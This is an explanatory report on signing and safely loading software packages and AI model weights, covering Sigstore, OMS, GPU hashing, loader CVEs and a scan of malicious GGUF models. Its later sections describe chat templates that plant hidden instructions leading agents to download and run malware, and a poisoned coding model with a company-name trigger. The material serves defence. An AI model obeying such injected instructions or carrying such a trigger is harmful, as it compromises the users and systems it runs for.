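The log can't delete an entry, so a developer's email address stays public permanently. Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners and found that privacy concerns, organisational factors and difficulty fitting Sigstore into existing systems limited adoption. They sought current or likely users through professional contacts, so the interviews can't show how many organisations rejected Sigstore for these reasons. Signing from a build job avoids publishing an email address, because the certificate names a workflow instead of a person.

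Late detection is harder to fix. An outside researcher reported the TanStack malware at about 19:50, roughly half an hour after the first upload. The project had no alerts on its own releases. The report still came too late for anyone who had already installed a package, because the malware stole credentials immediately. A log helps people find out what happened and warn others, but users need other protection in the first hours.

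Waiting before installing new releases works well against attacks that use stolen credentials. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 such attacks, involving 41 malicious releases that stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41, and probably TanStack's malware too.

### How often anyone checks

*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) found in interviews at 13 organisations that experienced practitioners disagree on how much signing matters. Recent studies suggest that AI coding tools hardly ever check signatures unprompted.

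*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gave assistants packages with various signs of trustworthiness, including some signatures from the wrong issuer. In 2,114 trials, no assistant ran a command to verify a signature or attestation, so the study doesn't show whether an assistant would notice a wrong issuer. Where a release had a signature, assistants downloaded the signature or its key in only 3 of 384 trials.

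*Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined changes that AI agents made to code in real projects. Of 9,659 changes to files that automate builds and releases, only 23 (0.24%) mentioned a signature-checking tool. None of these removed a check, and seven added one. The low share suggests that agents seldom work on projects where the build checks signatures, but it isn't a failure rate, because many such files don't need to check a signature.

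A check is more likely to help people and agents if the installer does it for them. pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has an optional policy that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that use it. In the reconstructed attacks, the policy would have caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases. All 17 came from packages that had already published some evidence.

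The policy's weakness is that it accepts any valid identity. It checks what kind of evidence a release has, but not whose repository the evidence names. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 releases past the policy by adding evidence, and that for 13 of the 15, an attestation from a repository of their own would have been enough.

The policy also blocks legitimate releases. With it on, pnpm 10 failed to install 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of one security fix that a maintainer had uploaded by hand. Users can exempt releases, but should exempt only the exact versions they have reviewed. When pnpm blocked Axios 0.30.3, a genuine release, anyone who exempted the whole package also allowed the attacker's 0.30.4.

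## Signing model weights

Unlike a Python package, which usually arrives as one file, a model arrives as a folder. Publishers often split the weights across several very large files, alongside smaller files such as the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model takes as input. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

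### Why models need their own procedure

The small files released with a model's weights can change what the model does even if the weights stay the same. A chat template, for example, adds fixed text around each message before the model reads it. If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can alter the template and the signature check will still pass. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent this, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026).

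A publisher could pack the folder into one archive and sign that, as Linux distributors do with installation discs. Those discs seldom exceed about 6 GB, but a single weight file can be tens of gigabytes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that correcting one line of a configuration file would require signing and distributing the whole archive again. Signing each file separately avoids that, but someone could then combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid.

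Several companies can work on the same model. One trains it, another fine-tunes it on its own data, and a third quantises it, storing the weights with fewer bits so that they fit on a smaller computer. Each change invalidates the earlier signature, so each company has to sign its own version. A user who downloads the third version sees only the third company's signature.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, wants signatures to form a chain back to the original model. When CoSAI approved its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025, signed records of a model's origin were still a planned feature of the OMS software. Until publishers provide these records, a user who cares about the original model has to trust the description given by the last company in the chain. Someone who downloads an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with a particular base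 model, should check the signatures on both.

### From a folder to a signature

Sigstore's developers maintain the main program for making and checking these signatures, `model_signing`. It signs a model in five steps:

1. It hashes every file in the folder, using SHA-256 unless the publisher chooses another function.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software.
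4. It signs the statement and stores it with the signature in an "envelope".
5. It adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificates, and saves everything in a small separate file, usually `model.sig`.

The signature is detached (stored in its own file), so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model, and the same method works for any model format. The signature file is called a Sigstore bundle even when the publisher signed with an ordinary key, so a bundle's signature may not be in Sigstore's public log.

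To check a model, the program first verifies the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest. Signing works with default settings, but according to Sigstore's *model_signing*, there are "no sensible defaults" for verification, so the user has to choose a method and supply the expected key, certificate or identity.

### One changed byte, one extra file

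Suppose Fernhollow releases a small language model. The manifest has four entries, shown here with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

| File | What it holds | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| `model-00001-of-00002.safetensors` | First half of the weights | 91c4e07a |
| `model-00002-of-00002.safetensors` | Second half of the weights | 2fd8b613 |
| `config.json` | The model's dimensions and other settings | c07a35e9 |
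| `tokenizer.json` | The number for each piece of text | 5e19d482 |

The folder also contains `README.md`, a description for human readers. Fernhollow tells the program to ignore it so that the team can correct spelling mistakes without signing the model again.

In the tokenizer, "allow" has the number 4317 and "deny" has 4318. An attacker changes the 7 to an 8, so the model now receives the token for "deny" whenever a user types "allow". The file's length and the weights are unchanged, but the tokenizer's hash is different, so the check fails.

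| Change after signing | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters one byte of `tokenizer.json` | The hash is no longer 5e19d482 | Fails |
| Someone deletes `config.json` | A listed file is missing | Fails |
| Someone adds `helper.py` | A file is not in the manifest | Fails, unless the user chose to allow unsigned files |
| Someone rewrites `README.md` | Nothing, because it skips that file | **Passes** |
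| Someone substitutes an older release and its genuine signature | Every hash matches | **Passes** |
| Someone alters the weights and signs the folder again | Every hash matches, but the signer is wrong | Fails if the user specified the right signer |

Red Hat tried the second change on a real model, IBM's Granite, and the program reported a signature mismatch.

The extra file matters because some model loaders run Python code they find in the folder. From version 1.1.0 on, users can add `--ignore_unsigned_files`, which accepts files that aren't in the manifest. This helps someone who keeps notes beside the weights, but it also accepts `helper.py`, so it is safer to keep the notes elsewhere.

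If a publisher ignores a folder, the program skips everything in it, as Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* explains. An attacker can therefore add a file there without causing verification to fail. Publishers should ignore individual files instead. Since version 1.1.0, the program has also recorded ignored paths in the signature and skipped them automatically when a user checks the model, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. Users should read that list at least once.

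A `README.md` that signature verification ignores can still do harm, because people follow its instructions. An attacker who replaces the whole folder can sign it and list their own identity in the README as the one to expect. Users should get the expected identity from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own documentation.

OMS doesn't stop an attacker from serving an old release, because the old signature is still valid. A publisher that distributes models through The Update Framework can prevent this for users who have already received a newer list of files. Other users have to compare the version they received with the one the publisher announced.

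Version 1.0, the program's first stable release, had a serious bug. After a failed check, its command-line tool could also report that verification had passed, and it returned a success exit code to scripts. Sigstore fixed this in 1.0.1. A team that automates the check should run it on a deliberately damaged copy of a model and confirm that deployment stops.

### How long hashing takes

Hashing takes nearly all the time needed to sign or verify a model, and that time grows in proportion to the model's size. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 GB, so a computer that hashes 2 GB a second needs 70 seconds to hash it.

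Published timings vary a lot. In 2024 Sigstore reported checking a 14 GB model in 1.8 seconds. At that rate, 140 GB would take 18 seconds. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports times of up to 26 seconds for a model of about 8.6 GB, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, 140 GB would take about seven minutes. Neither figure reliably predicts the time on another machine, since the hash function, processor and disk all affect it.

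The program can hash large files in 1 GB pieces, several at a time. This makes the manifest longer, but the 140 hashes for the model above still take up only a few kilobytes. Hashing pieces in parallel won't help if the disk is the slow part. A hard drive that reads 0.2 GB a second needs almost 12 minutes to supply 140 GB.

A one-minute delay matters little when a team downloads a model once, but it matters more for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises, since each server may load its own copy.

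### Which key to sign with

OMS works with several kinds of key and certificate:

| Option | What the recipient needs | Who vouches for the signer's name | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | Nobody | If someone steals the key, the publisher has to warn every user directly |
| Certificate chain | The root certificate | The authority that owns the root | Another certificate under the same root may also pass |
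| Hardware device | The public key or root certificate, as above | The same as above | An intruder who can use the device can still request signatures |
| Sigstore | The expected account or build job, and its login provider | The login provider and Sigstore's authority | Someone who takes over the account can sign |

A publisher can store the private key on a hardware device without changing how users check the signature. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes support for devices that use PKCS #11, a standard way for programs to communicate with hardware modules. The publisher exports the public key once and gives it to users.

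A private certificate chain or a signing key stored in hardware is usually enough for a company that shares models only between its own teams. A small group that publishes to strangers will probably do better with Sigstore, if it secures its accounts and monitors Sigstore's public log.

### Custom roots for models

A user who checks a certificate-based signature can tell the program which root to accept, such as a company's private root or a self-signed certificate made by the publisher. The program trusts that root only for that check, so it is far less dangerous than a root in the Windows trust store. Users don't need to install a model publisher's root for the whole machine.

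But whose models pass still depends on the file. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download NVIDIA's certificate from the company's service and give it to the program. An attacker who controlled that service could supply a false certificate and a matching model. So could someone on the network path who held the key to a root that the user's computer trusts for web connections.

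Recipients can reduce this risk in the way they obtain and store the certificate:

- Download the certificate once, then compare its thumbprint with one from a different source, such as a contact at the publisher. `model_signing` can display the thumbprints of the certificates it uses.
- Keep the confirmed copy with the company's own configuration files, where a second person has to approve any change. A script that downloads the certificate again before every check will accept a false one as soon as an attacker substitutes it.
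- Use a separate file for each publisher. If one file contains several roots, any of those publishers may be able to sign a model in another's place.
- When a publisher replaces its certificate, confirm the new one in the same way as the first.

NVIDIA's example command specifies a certificate file but no signer's name. If that file contains a company's general root certificate, a certificate that the company issued to an unrelated team might also pass verification. A company that signs models under a private root should therefore create a separate certificate authority for model signing.

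Users of version 1.1.1 also have to change the printed command to use `verify certificate`, because `verify` alone checks for a Sigstore signature.

The trust-configuration file for a private Sigstore instance needs the same care as a root certificate.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The website marks signed models with a "Signed" badge, and users can also list them from the command line. The badge shows only that NVIDIA has signed a model, so users still have to check the copy they download.

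NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. For example, its signature on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, shows which copy NVIDIA released but doesn't show that the copy matches Meta's release. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. It also sees value in signing again at publication.

**IBM** signs Granite, its family of open models, and labels the feature experimental. The command that IBM publishes shows how a user can state the expected signer:

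| Part of the command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `verify sigstore` | Checks a Sigstore signature |
| `--signature model.sig` | Reads the signature from this file |
| `--ignore-paths .git` | Skips the folder where Git, a version-control program, keeps its records; a second option skips `.gitattributes` |
| `--identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com` | Accepts only this account |
| `--identity_provider`, followed by an address at `sigstore.verify.ibm.com` | Accepts the account only if IBM's login service vouched for it |
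| `.` | Checks the current folder |

As with Cosign, the account and the login provider are what keep out an altered Granite that a stranger has signed.

IBM's explanation gives the same email address in lower case. Users should copy the capitalization in the command, because a case-sensitive comparison would treat the two as different. They also have to download the full weights before verifying them. Git can leave a short text file in place of each large file, which won't match the manifest.

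**Kaggle**, Google's platform for sharing models and data, has tested a simpler approach that requires no extra work from publishers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. The case study says that OMS is integrated into Kaggle, but the details describe an experiment.

Signing at upload makes the hub responsible for both the login and the signature. The signature can show that nobody has changed a model since the upload, but an attacker who takes over the hub might be able to sign a fake model under a real publisher's account. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor is true only if the publisher signs independently before uploading and the user checks for that publisher's identity.

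When version 1.0 of the software came out in April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face gave any indication that an uploaded model matched the one its creators had trained. Red Hat hoped for future integration with Hugging Face. In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that publishers were adopting OMS but that checking a downloaded model was still a manual step. Signing a whole release was still rare on open hubs in August 2026, so the largest hubs evidently don't require it.

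### Checking a model on the graphics processor

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), while `model_signing` hashes files on the CPU. Two research projects published in October 2025 moved the hashing to the GPU, partly for speed and partly to check the copy that will run.

Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry, which hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and combines the results in a Merkle tree, like the one in Sigstore's log. Sentry also works with systems that send weights from the disk to the GPU without passing them through the CPU.

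A model's layers are usually scattered across the GPU's memory. Sentry can copy them into one continuous area before hashing, but for GPT2-XL, the largest model in the tests, the copy took up another 8.6 GB. Hashing the layers in place was faster and needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

Sentry's faster design was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor. The highest speedup was for SHA-3, a hash function that OMS doesn't use. For SHA-256, OMS's default, Sentry's designs were 1.1 to 30 times faster on the main test machine, a smaller gain because ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256. Creating the signature itself took about 9 milliseconds.

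GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion parameters, so these tests don't show how Sentry performs on models a hundred times larger. Sentry also runs only on NVIDIA hardware. A tree of hashes over the weights in memory doesn't match the file hashes in an ordinary OMS manifest, so a publisher would have to provide a second signature for Sentry. Users would still need the OMS signature to protect the tokenizer and configuration.

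Sentry's signing method copies the private key into GPU memory, which gives up the protection of a hardware security module. A publisher could instead calculate the hash on the GPU and send only the hash to the module to sign.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), by two researchers at Intel, describes a similar system meant to run on GPUs from different makers. It processes a model in chunks if the GPU can't hold all of it. The system is intended to prevent an attacker from altering a model after the main processor has approved it but before the GPU runs it.

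They say that the GPU cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but the text of their paper gives no measured timings. The "minutes" figure is also uncertain, because they estimate elsewhere that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The improvement could still be large, but Sentry's figures are better evidence for it.

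The Intel design is also incomplete. It depends on a future Intel feature to prove in hardware that the check ran correctly. The paper's sample code reads and hashes the file, then opens it again to load the model. An attacker could swap the file between those two steps without being detected, which is the gap the design is supposed to close.

For most teams, a minute of ordinary hashing is good enough for now.

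### What a signature can't show

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that open models have serious supply-chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them. An attacker might replace a model with malware, or a publisher might train one with a vulnerable version of a software framework or on poisoned or restricted data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove facts about the datasets behind them.

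Signing deals well with the first risk if users know which publisher to expect. It does much less about the others, because the harm is already in the model when the publisher signs it. Sharif similarly notes in an internet draft that signing model files covers neither the origin of the training data nor the model's later answers.

Signed claims about training could help with this. A publisher might sign a list of hashes for its training files, and an auditor could later confirm that a file was on the list. But the list doesn't prove that the publisher trained the model on those files, or that it used no others. CoSAI accepts that such statements are claims by the signer. Users decide whose claims to believe, and can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied.

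Suppose someone slips poisoned examples into Fernhollow's training data, so that its coding model writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. The model behaves normally in Fernhollow's tests because none of them mentions that company. Fernhollow then signs and publishes the model. Users who check the signature can correctly confirm that these are the weights Fernhollow released, but the model will still write insecure code when a request mentions the company.

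Signing earlier doesn't solve this, because the behaviour develops during training. An honest conversion by someone else doesn't solve it either. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain that if the original weights are malicious, a user can repeat the quantisation exactly, get a perfect match and detect nothing.

Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and they attribute the sabotage to a lack of authenticity checks. Regular checks would expose someone who altered finished weights after a colleague had signed them, but not someone who interfered with the training itself.

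Finding trained-in behaviour takes testing, and testing can miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try. CoSAI suggests that publishers include test results in what they sign. That would stop others from changing a score, but it wouldn't make the test more thorough.

CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but it goes too far when it tells publishers that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help a publisher show that somebody else altered a copy, but if the fault was in the original, the signature is evidence that the publisher released it.

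After someone discovers a harmful model, the hashes in its manifest help administrators find and block exact copies. Fine-tuned and quantised versions have different hashes but may still behave the same way, so administrators also need a record of which models came from which.

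## Downloading and loading a model

Some files in a model's folder can run code on the computer that loads them. A valid signature doesn't prevent this, because a publisher can sign a program as easily as a set of weights. A team that uses someone else's model therefore has to check where the files came from and limit what those files can do.

### Six steps for a team

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented company with 140 laptops, wants to run Fernhollow's language model on its own server.

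1. **Confirm the publisher.** Larkmoor should start from Fernhollow's website and follow its link to the model hub. A polished description and a high download count prove nothing, since a fake copy of an OpenAI model had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

2. **Pin an exact revision.** Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, where every saved version has a 40-character commit hash. The name "main" points to whatever the publisher uploaded last, so two servers that start a week apart can load different models. In Hugging Face's libraries, the `revision` option accepts the full hash instead.

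3. **Verify the signature or the hashes.** If Fernhollow signs its models, Larkmoor checks the signature against the identity it expects. If not, it compares the files' SHA-256 hashes with a list from somewhere other than the repository. It should do this before deleting any files, because a signature check on the folder fails if a listed file is missing. Hashing a file doesn't run it.

4. **Keep only files that can't run code.** For the weights, this means the safetensors format. Larkmoor can then discard any pickle files and Python scripts. If Fernhollow offers only pickle, Larkmoor should convert the weights on an isolated machine that it can erase afterwards.

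5. **Load the model in isolation.** The first load belongs in a container or virtual machine with no network access, no cloud keys and no access to anyone's home folder. If something in the model does run, it will find little to steal and no way to send it out.

6. **Keep an internal copy.** Larkmoor stores the checked files with their hashes, the revision, the date and the name of the person who approved them. Its servers load the model only from there. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops Hugging Face's libraries from fetching anything else from the hub.

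Pinning works only if the program confirms that it received the pinned version. *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (Help Net Security, September 2026) described a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins. Each agent requested a pinned commit but didn't check that it got that commit, so an attacker could substitute other code while the pin still looked correct. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, but Copilot had no fix and Google was retiring Gemini CLI. The flaw affected plugins, not models, but it is a good reason to hash downloaded model files as well as pin their version.

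### What can run at each stage

| Stage | Files involved | What can run | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the settings | `config.json` and similar files | Normally nothing, but flaws have let a setting bring in an attacker's code | An up-to-date library |
| Building the model | Python files in the repository | Any Python code, if the user allows it | Leaving `trust_remote_code` off |
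| Preparing the tokenizer | Tokenizer files, sometimes with their own Python code | The same | The same |
| Reading the weights | Pickle files | Any Python code | Safetensors |
| Holding a conversation | The chat template | Template commands, which can add hidden text to the model's input | Reading the template and limiting what an agent may do |

**Pickle** is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call functions. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs harmful code as Python loads it, before anyone uses the model. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a `weights_only` option that accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values. A team that can't avoid pickle should turn this option on.

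Some models have a design that Hugging Face's libraries don't recognise, so the publisher supplies Python code to build them. The libraries run this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Otherwise they should stop with an error that names the file to inspect. If Larkmoor allows the code, it should read it first and make sure it runs the same version. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) found that some loading routes in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, fetched the newest code even when the settings came from an older commit. The library printed a warning but still ran the code. A separate option, `code_revision`, pins the code version.

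Configuration and tokenizer files mostly hold settings and word lists. The library uses the settings to choose which of its own routines to run, so a bug in the library can allow a setting to trigger other code.

The **chat template** is a small program. In software such as llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, the template can't reach the operating system, but it can add instructions that the user never sees. A model that only writes text can at worst mislead the reader, but if the model controls an agent that can run commands, a hidden instruction may be enough to make the agent download and start malware.

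### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Safetensors and GGUF both store weights as data, with no instructions to execute. They differ in what else fits in the file:

| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Older PyTorch models | Full-size models on hubs | Smaller copies for personal computers |
| Code that runs when the file loads | Yes, by design | No | No |
| Chat template | Usually in a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the file |
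| Unused data at the end | Possible | The loader refuses the file | Possible, and the loader ignores it |
| What to check besides the file | Everything, because loading it can run anything | The settings, template and Python files beside it | The template inside it, and its length |

A safetensors file begins with a list of its tensors (arrays of numbers) and where each one starts and ends. The loader rejects the file if the tensors don't exactly fill the rest of it. A GGUF loader reads the parts that the header lists and skips the rest. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that GGUF files can embed system instructions, which most people who download a model never look at.

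In any of the three formats, someone can hide data in the weights by changing their least significant digits. Neither that data nor a program at the end of a GGUF file can run unless something else extracts and starts it.

A model file in a data format can still be unsafe to load if it describes a complete model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) compares how five popular frameworks save models. Some formats hold only weights, and the user has to supply the model's design separately. Others hold everything, so the loader has to rebuild the design from the file. The researchers examined loaders advertised as doing this safely and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run any code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a framework that stores a model's design as JSON, a plain-text data format.

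Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that names and documentation that stress security lead users to trust these settings. That trust is misplaced if users skip isolation because a setting is described as "safe".

Loading weights can run an attacker's code even in a library that refuses custom code. In December 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers GLM4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution* (2025) disclosed a flaw in how the Transformers library reads the weights of one family of models. The flaw could let an attacker run code with the permissions of the program loading the weights.

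### When users refused custom code and it ran anyway

In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws in transformers and in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. Most of the flaws let a repository run its own code even though the user had left `trust_remote_code` off.

| Library and flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| diffusers, CVE-2026-44827 | The check missed code that the loader then found and ran | 0.38.0 |
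| diffusers, CVE-2026-45804 | Someone could change the repository between the check and the full download | 0.38.0 |
| diffusers, CVE-2026-44513 | The check looked at the wrong repository, or didn't happen at all for a model in a local folder | 0.38.0 |
| transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | A setting in the model's configuration made the library fetch and run code from another repository | 5.3.0 |
| transformers, CVE-2026-5241 | The model's configuration overrode the user's refusal | 5.5.0 |
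| transformers, CVE-2026-80047 | The library saved the repository's code to disk before asking the user, though it still asked before running it | No fix as of 1 September 2026 |

The three diffusers flaws had the same cause. The library first downloaded the model's settings and used them to check whether the repository contained custom code. It then downloaded the other files, read the settings again and loaded whatever they specified. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program approves one thing and later uses another. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-44513*, the developers put the check in the download step rather than where the library loads code, so any route that skipped the download also skipped the check.

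This mattered particularly to careful teams that kept an internal copy of a model and loaded it from a local folder, because that was one of the routes without a check. If the copy contained custom components, an affected version would run them without requiring approval. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the loading step, which covers both routes.

Pinning to a commit would have blocked CVE-2026-45804, because both downloads would have come from that commit. Without a pin, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to act between the two downloads in Zaban and Shani's tests. That is too short to catch a chosen victim, but an attacker could still catch a few users of a busy repository. The library has about 7 million downloads a month.

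For teams that can't update diffusers yet, the maintainers recommend loading only audited repositories and searching local copies, including their subfolders, for unexpected Python files, according to The Hacker News.

The first transformers flaw in the table affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reports that people had downloaded those versions about 232 million times before the fix. Far fewer computers were exposed, because the flaw also required kernels, an optional package that speeds up models on graphics processors. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* reports about 1.7 million downloads of that package over the same period. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, argues that the exposed computers were often the most valuable targets,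 since servers with graphics processors tend to hold cloud credentials and private data.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Hugging Face released the fix, which blocks the dangerous settings and asks for consent before loading outside kernels, on 4 March. Nearly three months later, the vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly transformers downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week. Many of these downloads probably came from automated builds with an old version number in their settings. Pinning a library, unlike pinning a model, means somebody has to keep watching for security fixes.

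The second flaw was in the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) explains that the library read its permission setting from the downloaded configuration, so the publisher could make a decision meant for the user.

In *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), the CERT Coordination Center warned about versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. Even if a user refuses a model's remote code, the library saves a copy in its cache, where a later load that the user does trust might use it. Until a fix is available, the center advises clearing `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` regularly and avoiding the affected function with untrusted models.

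Teams should therefore use at least diffusers 0.38.0 and transformers 5.5.0, and check for a newer release that fixes the cache problem. They should still load unfamiliar models in isolation, because everyone who relied on the refusal setting alone was exposed to flaws that nobody had reported yet.

### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Downloads had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃 in the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

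Two accounts had uploaded the five models. One of them, Mir2k, published two that contained a Windows remote-access trojan, stored after the model data, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. The models worked normally. On the day of the scan, the account changed both chat templates so that each model began its answers with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

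The other account, timdedid, published three models that contained no program. When a user's message contained certain words, the models' chat template added a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and downloading a file was not enough to infect anyone with the trojan. A user had to run the command or an agent had to follow the hidden instruction, and it is unknown how many did.

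Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that isn't the overall risk of meeting a malicious model. The count excludes everything Hugging Face had already removed, including the fake OpenAI model. People also don't choose models at random, and attackers pick names to attract them. 黃 reports that Mir2k used the names of popular models that hadn't come out yet.

The usual defences would have worked to different degrees:

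| Defence | Mir2k's two models | timdedid's three models |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning a revision | Keeps out the changed template if the team pinned before 26 November, but the trojan is still in the file | No help if the template was already malicious |
| Requiring a signature from a known publisher | Keeps them out | Keeps them out |
| Accepting any valid signature | No help, because the attacker can sign too | No help, for the same reason |
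| Ordinary antivirus scan | Can miss the trojan, since one of the two copies was compressed | Finds nothing, because the file contains no malware |
| Scan made for GGUF files | Finds the extra data and the changed template | Finds the template |
| Using safetensors instead | Removes the hiding place, but not the risk from templates | No help, because the same template works from a separate file |

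Requiring a signature from a known publisher would have worked best, but in 2026 a team with this rule would have had to reject most models, including legitimate ones, because few publishers on open hubs signed whole releases. The rule would have worked against Mir2k's invented releases because the real publisher hadn't released a model under that name, so no genuine signature existed.

Pinning the earlier version would have given a team time. The team would have had a dormant trojan on disk, but the model wouldn't have suggested the command that started it. A GGUF template is part of the file, so the change on 26 November also changed the file's hash. A team that compared each download's hash with its own record would have noticed the change.

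Düzgün offers a free scanner, gguf-radar, which looks for suspicious templates and extra data without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean file with the same weights. The publisher's signature on the original won't match the rebuilt file, so the team needs to record a new hash or sign the new file internally. If the publisher is untrustworthy, deleting the model makes more sense than cleaning it, because the weights may also be harmful.

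Removing the repositories didn't remove every copy. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on 29 November from Ollama, a program and library for running models locally. It was called `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber`, and its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it by its SHA-256 hash, without downloading it. Administrators can search their own computers for the files using the hashes in Düzgün's report.

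People shouldn't paste a command into a terminal just because a model suggested it, however plausible the explanation. People who run agents should set them to ask before executing commands. Anyone who ran Mir2k's command should disconnect the computer, reinstall the operating system and change their passwords from another device.

### Why the signature doesn't cover a quantised copy

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised copies, often made by someone other than the original publisher. Liu and Tsai asked whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy came from the original weights. The most convincing way would be to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

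Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough information for a bit-for-bit rebuild. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but no repository recorded the compiler and processor settings used for the conversion.

These settings matter because of rounding. A quantised file divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, which is multiplied by a scale shared across the block. For example, a weight of 0.73 is stored as 7 whether the scale is 0.100 or 0.104, but the first scale gives 0.700 and the second gives 0.728. The conversion program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice. When two scales are almost equally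 good, that tiny difference can change which one the program keeps, and the file then has a different hash even though the model behaves almost the same.

The result of 0 out of 198 reflects what was recorded and doesn't prove that rebuilding is impossible. The GGUF format has no standard field for the compiler settings, so every file had to fail that part of the test. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories and succeeded with only one using the published description. After they added the compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model, they rebuilt seven of the eight on an ordinary Intel-type processor and five on an ARM processor. The eighth came from an older version of the conversion software, and none of the settings they tried reproduced it.

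An attempt to recreate the calibration data, which the conversion program uses to determine which weights matter most, produced slightly different values even with the same text and software version. These differences changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a copy therefore has to supply the calibration file itself.

The publisher's signature on the full-size weights can't match any changed version, including a volunteer's honestly quantised copy. The volunteer's own signature shows who made the copy, but not whether they made other changes to the weights.

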